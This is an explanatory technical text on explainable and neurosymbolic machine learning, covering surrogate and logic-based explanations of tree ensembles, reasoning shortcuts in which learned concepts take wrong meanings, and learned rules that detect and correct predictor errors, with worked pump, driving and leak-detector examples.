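Explanations that match the predictor equally well can often differ. On the two datasets for which Srinivasan and colleagues had the most detailed expert rankings of chemical concepts, those rankings affected the choice between rules of equal fidelity about 80 per cent of the time. Burger fitted LIME's linear surrogates to a random forest trained on census data. When he broke the links between features in the sample used for fitting, the surrogates matched the forest about as well as before, but the most important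 feature changed in 16 to 20 per cent of cases. Drawing a new sample in the same way changed it in 8 per cent of cases, so chance accounts for part of the instability.

Retraining the predictor can change the reasons for its outputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that networks with similar accuracy can differ in how much they rely on each input, especially if they start training from different random weights. The explanatory model therefore needs to be checked again after every retraining.

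An engineer can test whether the pump predictor uses current or load by querying it with a high current and a low load. But if no real pump has that combination, the engineer may learn little about how the predictor treats the pumps in the plant. Methods such as LINDA-BN that perturb each feature separately create many such cases. In a breast-cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. Burger classed 66 per cent of the perturbed copies as unusual when he perturbed the two separately, and 12 per cent when he preserved the correlation.

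In a test with five census features, about 73 per cent of Burger's copies were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Many people have zero for both, and adding random noise to two zeros makes at least one of them negative three times in four. Preserving correlations didn't help, but drawing copies from the 150 most similar real records removed the problem. LIME's own sampler, on a different set of features, produced impossible copies only 0.2 per cent of the time, so the problem depends heavily on the data.

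For the pump's surrogate, the engineer should count the impossible copies, measure fidelity on fresh cases close to pump 7, and refit the surrogate several times to see whether the main reason changes. Another useful measure is instability, which *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines as the error of one case's local surrogate when it approximates the predictor on the nearest neighbouring cases.

### What an arrow in a surrogate means

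Random perturbation is an experiment on the predictor. Changing only the recorded current can show that this input affects the forecast. The experiment doesn't change the pump's actual current, so it can't show whether reducing that current would cool the pump.

Minn calls LaPLACE's graphs cause-and-effect explanations, which is reasonable only if "effect" means the classifier's prediction. An arrow from a defendant's race to predicted reoffending would be evidence about the classifier, not about why people reoffend. Some LINDA-BN graphs have arrows from the predicted class to the features, although a prediction can't change its own inputs. Moreira and colleagues themselves warn against reading those arrows as causal.

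### Explanations that hold by proof

An engineer can explain a tree ensemble's prediction without a surrogate by using a solver to compute an abductive explanation directly from the trees' tests and leaf values. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other features take. Removing any value from the set would lose the guarantee.

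Suppose a boosted ensemble has three trees and raises an alarm if their outputs add up to more than 0:

- Tree 1 returns 2 if the current is above 12 amperes, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 returns 1 if the load is above 80 per cent, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 3 returns 0.5 if the pump is over five years old, and −0.5 otherwise.

A six-year-old pump with a current of 14 amperes and a load of 85 per cent scores 3.5, which triggers the alarm. The method frees one feature at a time and asks whether any values of the free features could cancel the alarm:

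| Features free to vary | Lowest possible sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.5 | Leave age out |
| Age and load | 0.5 | Leave load out |
| Age, load and current | −2.5 | Keep current |

The explanation is "the current is 14 amperes". In a real ensemble, several trees test the same feature, and the lowest leaves may require contradictory values, such as a current both below 10 and above 15 amperes. The solver rules out such combinations. It needs one check per feature, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which surveys encodings for random forests and boosted trees. Finding the smallest explanation is harder.

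These explanations aren't unique either. If the method frees current first, the sum can't fall below 0.5, so current drops out and the explanation becomes "the load is 85 per cent and the pump is six years old". Both explanations are true of the ensemble, whereas two surrogates with equal fidelity may both be wrong about it. An operator who wants to know what would have cancelled the alarm needs a contrastive explanation, which lists features that would have to change together, here either current and load or current and age. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) computes several such types of explanation within one logical framework, but listing every explanation of a large forest can take too long.

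In *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*, Chagas, Viana and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a boosted ensemble that predicts sudden death in patients with a parasitic heart disease. For each of 120 patients, they fixed the features in the explanation, gave the others random values 100 times, and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same. They also tested LIME and Anchors, which uses sampling to search for a short if-then rule.

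| Method | Class unchanged, low / high risk | Average number of features, low / high risk | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 85% / 74% | 2.0 / 3.6 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 99% / 98% | 10 (fixed) | 0.05–0.06 |
| Logic-based | 100% / 100% | 6.3 / 3.9 | 0.32–0.38 |

The 100 per cent result follows from the proof, so the experiment only confirms that the software works. The test also favours the logic-based method, because LIME doesn't guarantee that its features are enough to determine the class. No medical experts have evaluated the explanations yet.

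Because the guarantee covers all values of the free features, including impossible ones, explanations can be longer than necessary. For example, if no pump with a load above 80 per cent draws less than 12 amperes, adding this fact to the solver makes "the load is 85 per cent" a sufficient explanation by itself.

The usual guarantee also covers only the predicted class, so the probability can still change. With the current fixed at 14 amperes, the alarm's score can fall from 3.5 to 0.5, which lowers its probability from 0.97 to 0.62 if the scores are log-odds. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends the method to the model's confidence, which matters for a hybrid whose rules use the probability. For pump 7's regressor, a solver could find which readings guarantee a forecast between 82 and 86 °C. That guarantee would hold even if the real temperature were 95 °C, because it covers only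 what the trees compute.

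## Checking that intermediate concepts mean what their names say

The risk that a network gives a concept such as "worn" the wrong meaning is greatest when it learns its concepts only from the final answers, as in digit addition. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, illustrate it with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian:

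```
stop :- red_light.
stop :- pedestrian.
```

The training pictures are labeled only "stop" or "go". Suppose the network learns to output `red_light` whenever a pedestrian is in view. The car still stops every time it should, so training never corrects the mistake. Researchers use the term "reasoning shortcut" for a wrong assignment of meanings that still gives correct answers.

### Counting the possible meanings

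A scene has one of four true states: neither a red light nor a pedestrian, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. A mapping specifies which state the network outputs for each true state. The car may go only in the first state, so the network has to identify that one correctly. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can output any of the three for each of them without changing the answer. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings with correct answers, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

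In general, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains, M states that share an answer multiply the number of mappings by M^M, so the number grows very quickly. Adding a green light that this rule ignores gives six "stop" states and two "go" states, so there are 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 mappings. BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam pictures, is more complicated still. It is one of the tasks in rsbench, a set of tests for reasoning shortcuts that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. The BDD-OIA rules derive four yes-or-no actions from 20 concepts. The concepts have about a million combinations and the actions at most 16, so a great many combinations must share an answer, even if most never occur on a road.

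The number of possible mappings falls sharply if each concept has its own part of the input. If one detector receives only the traffic light and another only the road, a scene with neither hazard forces each detector to stay off when its part shows no hazard. A scene with only a red light then forces the first detector on, and a scene with only a pedestrian forces the second on, so only the intended mapping remains.

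This depends on the training pictures containing those scenes. If every red light in them appeared with a pedestrian, the light detector could always stay off without causing a wrong answer. The rule also has to use the concept. A separate detector for the green light could output anything, because no answer depends on it.

### When the rule changes

A shortcut does no harm if people need only correct answers that obey the rule, but it can cause errors when they reuse the concepts. In the example from Marconato and colleagues, the trained network is used in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive at them instead of stopping.

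Of the 27 mappings, 15 would do this in at least one state, and only four give the right answer in every state. The ordinary car's accuracy is the same under all 27.

The car's explanations are wrong even before anyone changes the rule. When it stops for a pedestrian, its derivation gives a red light as the reason, even though every step is valid. Formal verification can fail in the same way. An engineer might prove that the car always stops when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof doesn't cover cases where `pedestrian` stays false while someone is crossing.

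### Why accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

Write g for a true state, α for a mapping and β for the answer that the rules give to a state. A mapping keeps every training answer right if

$$\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\quad\text{for every state } g \text{ in the training data}$$

The intended mapping, which leaves every state unchanged, always meets this condition. Any other mapping that meets it is a shortcut. Training raises the probability of the correct answers, and a shortcut can make them just as probable as the intended mapping can. More pictures of the same kinds of scene therefore don't rule out shortcuts, and neither does testing the answers on held-out pictures.

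Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four causes, which correspond to the parts of this count:

- **The knowledge.** With two yes-or-no concepts a and b, the answer 2a + b is different for each of the four states, so it allows no shortcuts. The answer "a or b" is the same for three of them.
- **The training data.** Only states that occur in the data have to satisfy the condition.
- **The training objective.** The usual objective rewards correct answers and nothing else.
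- **The family of models.** A flexible network that receives the whole picture can learn any mapping, while separate detectors can learn only a few.

Whether a network learns the intended meaning of each digit can depend on which examples are in the training data. Suppose a network reads each image separately, and the training data contain only two kinds of pair: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. Ten readings of the first pair and six of the second give the correct sum, so 60 mappings from images to digits fit the data. Adding pairs that show 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the intended mapping.

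With even weaker labels, a network can succeed without reading the digits at all. Marra, Genevès and colleagues describe a task with three images in which the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can satisfy it by classifying every image as 0.

### Conditions that rule shortcuts out

If a rule gives a different answer for every state, a network that gets all the answers right must have the right concepts. Few useful rules do this, since rules are usually meant to reduce many states to a few decisions.

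A weaker condition is that only the intended mapping fits. This covers only mappings that always assign the same state to a given true state, but a network can also divide its probability between states. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* gives a theorem that rules out these mixtures too, as long as dividing probability between states with different answers can't make an answer as certain as a single state would. DeepProbLog meets this requirement. The theorem also assumes that the input determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that training reaches the best possible fit on unlimited data.

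When one network reads every part of the input, a simple test is to give all the parts the same value and check that different values lead to different answers. Digit addition passes because the sums 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 are all different. Deciding whether two digits differ fails because two zeros and two ones both give the answer "no". The training data must contain such equal pairs, which the example with two sums did not.

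Passing the test does not rule out concept errors. With k images per example, the guarantee only bounds the concept error by a multiple of the k-th root of the answer error. If each example has two images and 1 per cent of answers are wrong, that root is 10 per cent.

### Checking the rules before training

An engineer can look for shortcuts before training. The rsbench tool countrss turns the conditions on a mapping into a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions by approximate model counting. The estimate assumes that the network processes the objects in the input separately, so it can be far too low for a network that processes the whole input at once.

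*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) instead uses a logic solver to search for any mapping other than the intended one that also satisfies the constraints. In the paper's first example, a network must tell apart the digits 0 to 3, knowing only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy these constraints. Revealing the true value of the first digit leaves two, and also revealing the second leaves one.

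A quicker check is to swap two values and see whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. But Takemura and colleagues show that a shortcut can exist even when every swap breaks a rule. Suppose three concepts take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the concept before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks a rule, but the rules still hold if all three values are raised by one, so there is a shortcut that the check misses.

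The solver's result also depends on whether it considers only one-to-one mappings, which is the main setting in the paper. Take the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, with digits from 0 to 4. The intended mapping is the only one-to-one mapping that gets every sum right. But a network could also get them all right by reading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Bortolotti and colleagues include this task in rsbench as one with guaranteed shortcuts. The solver can also search without the one-to-one restriction, and engineers should use that setting because nothing stops a network from merging two concepts.

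Takemura and colleagues also sort shortcuts by symmetry, treating two as the same failure if a single relabelling of the values turns one into the other. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects that their definition requires all concepts to share one list of values, whereas colours and shapes have different lists. On a task with both, padding the lists to equal length left 90.91 per cent of pairs of valid mappings unexplained by symmetry, while definitions suited to the task left none. The choice of definition affects how engineers classify shortcuts but doesn't change how many there are.

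Deciding exactly whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every set of rules. For a rule set as small as the pump's, though, a solver can list the alternatives.

### How independence hides the doubt

If the data don't determine what a concept means, the network's probabilities should at least reflect that uncertainty. Most hybrids can't represent it because they treat the concepts as independent given the input.

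If a network shown a picture of a pedestrian can't determine which of its two outputs means "pedestrian", it should reflect that uncertainty by giving probability 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only". The car would then stop with probability 1, since both states require it. But a network with independent outputs can only represent this uncertainty by setting each concept's probability to 0.5, which also gives probability 0.25 to "neither". This lowers the probability of stopping to 0.75, which training penalises. To bring it back to 1, the network has to become certain of at least one concept. An operator who then reads "red light, probability 1" is seeing a side effect of training rather than evidence from the picture.

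van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, prove that hybrids with independent concepts can represent this kind of doubt only in extremely rare cases. They also tested it, on pairs of handwritten zeros and ones with labels for whether the two digits differ. All 20 training runs learned to give the right answers. In 11 of them, the network read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, and it was highly confident in those readings.

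A second network took both images together and output a probability for each of the four combinations. It also learned the right answers, and when the digits differed, it gave 0.5 to each of the two valid combinations. Its training objective favored spreading probability evenly over every combination that fits the label. The same objective would produce an even split on digit addition, where a network that reads each image separately can identify the digits, so an even split doesn't always mean that the data are ambiguous.

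### What trained hybrids have learned

A shortcut need not affect every case. Xu trained hybrid models on digit arithmetic and looked for test cases where the model misread digits but still gave the right answer. All 94 such errors occurred when the correct answer was a product equal to zero, because if one digit is 0, the product is 0 however the network reads the other digit. None occurred at the 48 answers that Xu's theory had identified as safe. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 took the role of zero, the errors moved to 7.

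Many of these were probably ordinary misreadings that the rule happened to hide, since independent misreadings at the networks' own error rates would have produced 6.2 per training run, compared with the actual 9.4. Either way, the effect for an operator is the same. In the pump program, a hot pump has a fault whatever its vibration and wear, so mistakes about those two concepts in hot pumps would similarly not affect the answers.

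Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, asked people to judge the concepts behind correct answers. The task was to name a plant from a photograph of a leaf. A network described the leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a decision tree from a forestry database turned the description into a name. The network was trained through the hybrid system Scallop, with only the plant's name as the label. Stein and colleagues picked leaves that this hybrid had named correctly and that a second hybrid, which used the pretrained model Gemini to describe the leaves, had named incorrectly. The table shows how often the judges considered the trained network's description wrong. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between judges, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

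| | Margin | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged wrong | 58.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Agreement between judges (kappa) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

So the judges rejected most of the margins and shapes behind these correct names. The figures don't give the error rate for all correct answers, because the study used only leaves on which the two hybrids differed, and those were often hard to describe. The judges agreed with each other only moderately on margin and shape, and hardly at all on texture. Mentioning texture in an explanation is of little use if people can't check it against the picture.

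Sometimes the error was in the program. One leaf was folded and looked oblong, and Gemini labeled it oblong, but the species has elliptical leaves, and the tree reached the right name only if the label was "elliptical". Training rewards a network for outputting the label that leads the program to the right answer, even when the picture shows something else. Stein and colleagues call both this and ordinary shortcuts "symbol hallucination".

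They made the same comparison on two tasks with known concepts. Among the questions that only the trained hybrid answered correctly, its concepts were correct for 14 per cent of those about pictures of simple objects and none of those about family relations in a text. For one story, it reached the right answer from the unsupported claim that Benjamin was Timothy's son.

### Remedies and what they cost

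Each remedy removes some of the 27 mappings in the driving example, assuming that all four kinds of scene occur in training:

| Remedy | What it needs | Mappings left |
|---|---|---|
| Label both concepts in pictures with only a pedestrian | Annotators | 9 |
| Reconstruct each picture from its concepts | A second network | 6 |
| Train on the ambulance's emergency rule as well | Answers for a second task | 4 |
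| Give each detector its own part of the picture | Reliable object detection | 1 |
| Train an ensemble | Five to ten networks | 27, with some doubt made visible |

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy, but they usually take the most work. A flexible network can fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get others wrong, so in the worst case annotators must label every combination. Using a separate detector for each concept avoids this, because what a detector learns about red lights applies whether or not a pedestrian is present. Another version needs fewer labels: annotators label a few typical examples of each concept, and the network learns to classify new inputs by their similarity to these prototypes. In theory this removes as many shortcuts as full labelling, but only if the examples of each concept form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation.

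A second task helps only if it separates states that the first one doesn't. Training on the ambulance's rule ensures that the network reports pedestrians correctly, because the correct answers under that rule are equivalent to labels for `pedestrian`. When a pedestrian is present, the network may still miss a red light or report one that isn't there.

In the digit example with 60 mappings, also asking whether the first digit is greater than the second leaves 15. Asking for the product instead leaves four, because exchanging 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, changes neither their sum nor their product. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* recommends the product and states that only the intended mapping then remains, but that requires using the sum, the product and the comparison together. The two extra sums mentioned earlier also leave only the intended mapping, without adding a new task.

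Extra rules can work in a similar way. A rule that a light can't be red and green at once stops the network from reporting a pedestrian as a red light when the light is green. This takes little effort if an expert can think of such a rule and the data contain such scenes, but it doesn't work for arithmetic, where an added rule would change what addition means.

**Reconstruction** trains a second network, called a decoder, to rebuild the input from the first network's concepts. This prevents the first network from merging states that look different, but that network can still swap them. Rebuilding is easy for a digit but so hard for a street scene that the method is impractical there without extra information such as object outlines. Contrastive learning trains the network to give the same concepts to altered copies of one input and different concepts to different inputs. It is easier to run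 and has a similar effect, but without a guarantee.

**Ensembles of networks** reveal shortcuts but don't remove them. A method called bears trains several networks to learn different concepts while still giving the right answers. One network may label a pedestrian as a red light, and another may label a red light as a pedestrian. Their averaged prediction is uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. In experiments that *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* summarises, bears revealed shortcuts better than other methods of estimating uncertainty, and five to ten networks were enough.

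The builder has to run the rules for each network separately and then average the answers. Averaging the concepts first and passing them to the program as independent facts would bring back the stopping probability of 0.75. The uncertainty can also reduce the number of labels needed, since annotators can start with the concepts on which the networks disagree most.

**Pretrained models** learn their concepts from a much larger body of pictures and text, so the rules of one task don't determine what a word means. Stein and colleagues compared the best hybrid that uses a pretrained model with the best hybrid trained through the rules. The pretrained hybrid was more accurate on family relations (by 39 percentage points) and pictures of simple objects (15 points). It was less accurate on sums of five digits (by 11 points), handwritten formulas (25 points) and leaves (31 points).

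Adding 3 per cent random noise to the images cut the trained hybrid's accuracy by 21 points on formulas and 11 on leaves, and the pretrained hybrid's by 6 on each. The pretrained models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so newer ones may well do better. Pretrained models can still misidentify basic visual concepts, and a specialised term such as "worn" may mean something different in an industrial plant from what it means on the internet.

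In tests, methods for preventing shortcuts have worked much better on digit addition than on driving scenes. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, concept labels, several tasks, prototypes, reconstruction and abductive learning have each prevented all shortcuts on some version of digit addition. On the driving dataset BDD-OIA, researchers have tried concept labels, prototypes, abductive learning and a penalty that spreads probability over more concepts, but none of these prevented all shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and find that the way a system couples its network to the logic is also critical to reducing shortcuts.

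Labels on concepts may not be enough if the system also learns its rules, as neurosymbolic decision trees do. It can learn the right concepts but the wrong rules, so an engineer has to check both.

### A procedure for checking a system

The following steps use the pump, and they apply to any hybrid whose explanations name learned concepts.

1. **Find out what each concept learned from.** The regressor learned from measured temperatures, so "hot" needs only the usual tests of accuracy and calibration. If networks for vibration and wear learned only from records of faults, they need all the steps below.

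2. **Exchange the names in the rules.** The rule `fault :- vibrating, worn` means the same with its two conditions exchanged, so records of faults can't show which is which. One network that receives all the readings could learn any of 5⁵ × 3³ = 84,375 mappings, because five of the eight states mean a fault and three do not. If each concept has its own sensor and the records cover all eight states, only the intended mapping remains. For larger programs, use a solver or a counting tool, and include only states that occur in the records.

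3. **Train several copies from different random starting weights and compare their concepts.** Disagreement reveals a problem without any labels, but agreement is weaker evidence. In the experiment with zeros and ones, 11 of 20 runs swapped the digits. At that rate, five independent copies would all agree about 7 per cent of the time, and in most of those cases all five would be wrong.

4. **Have people label a sample of cases.** They should not know what the network reported. Two people should label each case, since a concept on which they can't agree doesn't belong in an explanation. Include some random cases, some on which the copies disagree, and some where another concept already decides the answer, such as hot pumps for checking vibration and wear.

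5. **Tabulate the true states against the reported ones.** Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish swapped concepts from merged ones. Bortolotti and colleagues measure merging by the share of possible states that the network never reports. In the driving example, a network that reports every hazard as "red light only" uses two of the four states and scores 0.5. A network that swaps red lights and pedestrians scores 0, although it is just as misleading.

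6. **Test the concepts under a different rule.** A plant might use "worn" to decide when to order new bearings. Check those decisions on pumps that are worn but not vibrating, and on pumps that vibrate but are not worn.

7. **Repair the concepts and test again.** If the network has consistently swapped two concepts, renaming its outputs is enough. If it has merged them, no renaming can recover the difference, and it needs new labels, tasks or inputs. Repeat the checks after every retraining, because another run may learn a different shortcut.

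The operator's screen should not present a concept as a reason until the concept passes its check. For a pump with an untested wear network, the screen could still show the fault probability and the temperature forecast, and mark "worn" as an unverified output of the network.

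## Correcting predictions with learned error rules

A plant can record its predictor's mistakes by comparing predictions with what technicians later find. If the mistakes cluster in recognisable circumstances, a learning algorithm can turn those circumstances into rules. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023) introduced error detection and correction rules for this purpose in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*.

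### Erasing a label or replacing it

Suppose a leak detector sometimes mistakes rainwater for a leak. Two rules could deal with this:

```
error(X)          :- predicted(X, leaking), rain(X).
corrected(X, dry) :- predicted(X, leaking), rain(X).
```

The detection rule erases the label "leaking" from any photograph taken in the rain, which leaves the pump's state unknown. The correction rule changes the label to "dry". In the original method, each label has one detection rule and one correction rule. A rule can list several conditions, and any one of them triggers it. Correction rules run after detection rules and can relabel only photographs that have lost their label.

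A condition can be any yes-or-no fact about the surroundings, the sensor or the predictor. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) reports that researchers have taken conditions from domain knowledge, from the predictor's own labels at another level of detail, and from other predictors. People list the candidate conditions, and an algorithm uses past cases to pick the useful ones.

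### Choosing the conditions

Suppose the detector labels 100 photographs "leaking" and is right about 80 of them. It misses another 20 leaks, so there are 100 real leaks in all. The engineer allows the rule to lose at most 5 per cent of these, which means five correct labels. There are three candidate conditions:

| Condition | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 6 | 4 |
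| A second detector's label is "dry" | 9 | 3 |
| Taken at night | 7 | 8 |

The algorithm of Xi and colleagues discards "night" because it would lose eight correct labels. It adds the second detector's disagreement, which catches the most errors, and then checks whether adding rain would stay within the limit. If four of the wrong labels and two of the correct ones meet both conditions, the pair flags 11 wrong labels and five correct ones. That just meets the limit, so the algorithm adds rain to the rule. This greedy search can miss the best combination, though there are mathematical guarantees on how closely it approximates that combination.

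In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) replace the fixed limit with the goal of maximizing the F1 score for finding errors. The pair of conditions above flags 16 labels, including 11 of the 20 wrong ones, so its F1 score is 2 × 11 / (16 + 20) = 0.61.

When the list of candidate conditions is long, some can appear to predict errors by luck. If 200 conditions have nothing to do with the detector's errors and each flags ten labels, about one of them will flag six or more wrong labels. Several of these studies also learn the rules from the predictor's own training data. A predictor that has memorised that data makes few mistakes on it, and they may differ from the mistakes it makes later, so it is safer to learn the rules from held-out records.

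### When a flag helps

Of the 100 "leaking" labels, 80 are correct. With the rain condition alone, the rule erases ten labels, four of which were correct, so 76 of the remaining 90 are correct. Precision, the share of "leaking" labels that are correct, rises from 0.80 to 76/90 ≈ 0.844.

The general result follows from the same count. Let P be the precision beforehand, s the share of labels that the rule flags, and c the share of flagged labels that are wrong. The rule removes s(1 − c) correct labels and leaves 1 − s labels, so the new precision is (P − s(1 − c)) / (1 − s). Subtracting P gives

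$$P_{\text{new}}-P=\frac{s}{1-s}\,\big(c-(1-P)\big)$$

For the rain rule, this is 0.1/0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.044. Shakarian and colleagues prove the identity without assuming independence. Precision rises exactly when c is greater than 1 − P, that is, when the flagged labels are wrong more often than the detector's "leaking" labels overall.

That requirement is easy to meet. A condition that flags 20 labels, only five of them wrong, raises precision from 0.80 to 65/80 = 0.81 but erases 15 correct labels. Erasing labels can never increase recall, the share of real leaks that the detector finds. The rain rule lowers recall from 0.80 to 0.76.

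Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how the plant handles flagged alarms. If an ordinary leak alarm stops the pump but a flagged one has a technician check the pump first, the rule prevents six needless stoppages and delays four justified ones. If the system discards flagged alarms without notifying anyone, four pumps continue to leak.

A condition can also stop working when the predictor is used in a new place. Suppose that in a new plant 70 per cent of the detector's "leaking" labels are wrong, but only 60 per cent of those on rainy photographs are. The rule would then erase the rainy-photograph labels, which are more reliable than the rest, and lower precision. Conditions based on contradictions are more likely to keep working. If a predictor labels one vehicle as both a tank and a model of lorry, at least one label is wrong wherever the picture was taken.

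### Why a replacement is harder

Correcting an error requires a new label that is probably right, not just evidence that the old label is probably wrong, which is enough to detect the error. With only two labels, if one is probably wrong, the other is probably right. Six of the ten rainy photographs show dry pumps, so changing all ten labels to "dry" makes six of them right instead of four.

Even this correction can lower the precision of the new label. Suppose the detector labelled another 900 photographs "dry", 880 of them correctly. Changing the ten "rainy" photographs to "dry" raises the number of correct labels from 960 to 962 in 1,000, but lowers the precision of "dry" from 0.978 to 0.974. Shakarian and colleagues prove that precision falls whenever the new label is right less often among the changed cases than among the cases that already had it.

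With more than two labels, a replacement can lower accuracy too. Suppose the ten flagged photographs show four leaks, three pumps with condensation, two with rainwater and one with spilt oil. "Leaking" is wrong six times in ten, but it is still the best single guess. Changing all ten labels to "condensation" would reduce the correct labels from four to three. A well-trained predictor usually picks the most probable label already, so to do better, the rule needs a condition that separates these photographs from one another.

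### Journeys: strong detection, weak correction

Xi and colleagues tested their rules on neural networks that classify GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, car or train. The rules' conditions came from a yes-or-no classifier for each kind of travel, plus a check for speeds above the maximum in the training data.

| Network | Errors found | Flags that were right | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
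|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 98.2% | 98.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| LRCN | 78.0% | 99.6% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| LRCN with attention | 94.1% | 99.9% | 75.1% | 76.3% |

The detection scores are unusually high and hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures if both describe the same test tracks. In 1,000 tracks, the CNN would make 245 errors and the rules would flag 244 labels, nearly all of them wrong. A crude method would be to take each label in turn and replace its flagged uses with whichever of the other four classes is most often the true one. This would correct at least a quarter of the wrong labels flagged and raise accuracy by nearly six points, whereas the actual rules did not raise it at all. This may be partly because the algorithm accepts a correction only if the new label would be right more often than the CNN's existing uses of that label are. The detection scores may also come from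 an easier setting. Later experiments have detected a far smaller share of the errors.

In a second test, Xi and colleagues left walking and driving out of the networks' training data. Rules learned from the same data improved accuracy by 6.4 to 8.5 per cent, although they could never assign the two missing labels. When the rule learner also received 20 per cent of the samples from the missing classes, accuracy improved by 17 to 18 per cent, to about 0.65 for all three networks, without any change to the networks themselves. This use is promising for a plant that acquires a new make of pump, because a few labelled cases may be enough to update the rules before anyone can retrain the predictor.

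### Images: rules that recover a hierarchy

Kricheli and colleagues worked with image classifiers that give each picture a broad label, such as "tank", and a specific one, such as "T-72". They did not give the rule learner the list of which specific labels belong to which broad ones, so it had to infer this from the errors, using conditions such as "the specific label is T-72". It could also use the outputs of weaker classifiers. The table compares F1 scores for finding errors.

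| Images | Neural error detector | Rules with a limit on lost labels | Rules chosen for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| OpenImage, 36 classes | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.66 |

So readable rules found errors at least as well as a second neural network trained to find them. But the most readable rules, which check whether the classifier's two labels contradict each other, can't have found most of the errors. On the military vehicles, the classifier got the specific label wrong in about 740 of 1,621 test pictures, while its two labels contradicted each other in only 126. Finding the other errors requires conditions based on another classifier's output. An operator who is given an explanation such as "another network disagreed" learns that the label is doubtful, but not what in the picture makes it doubtful.

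Kricheli and colleagues also used the recovered hierarchy to retrain the classifiers, with a penalty for breaking the learned constraints. Accuracy on specific labels rose from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent for military vehicles, from 85.8 to 86.3 for ImageNet and from 57.7 to 60.1 for OpenImage. Contradictions became less common in all three datasets. The comparison is with the original classifiers, so some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the constraints.

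### Metal prices: other predictors as conditions

With only two labels, erasing one means choosing the other. Lee, Ngu and colleagues (2024) used this in *Metal Price Spike Prediction via a Neurosymbolic Ensemble Approach* to combine neural networks that predict whether a metal's price will spike the next day. They defined a spike as a price more than two standard deviations from its recent average. A typical learned rule changes one network's "no spike" to "spike" if a particular second network predicts a spike.

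For each metal, the table shows the single network with the best F1 score, before and after adding the rules.

| Metal | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Copper | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Magnesium | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Nickel | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The cobalt test data contain roughly 60 spikes, so the rules caught about a dozen more. Precision barely changed, so the additional alarms were about as reliable as the old ones. However, the rules were compared with single networks, and an ordinary vote or average of the same networks might have improved detection as much. The rules also explain a spike only by naming the network that predicted it.

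### Deciding which of a language model's answers to check

In *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025), a small language model, Phi-3, turns a word problem into equations. To save money, a larger model such as GPT-4o revises the equations only if a detection rule flags them. A conventional solver then computes the answer. Some of the rules' conditions measure the complexity of the equations, for example how many there are, and others measure how much ten attempts at the same problem disagree. People wrote the candidate conditions, and about 100 labelled problems were enough to choose among them.

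The two test sets contain algebra problems (DRAW-1K) and school mathematics problems (GSM-8K). CRITIC is an earlier method that prompts the larger model to revise every answer.

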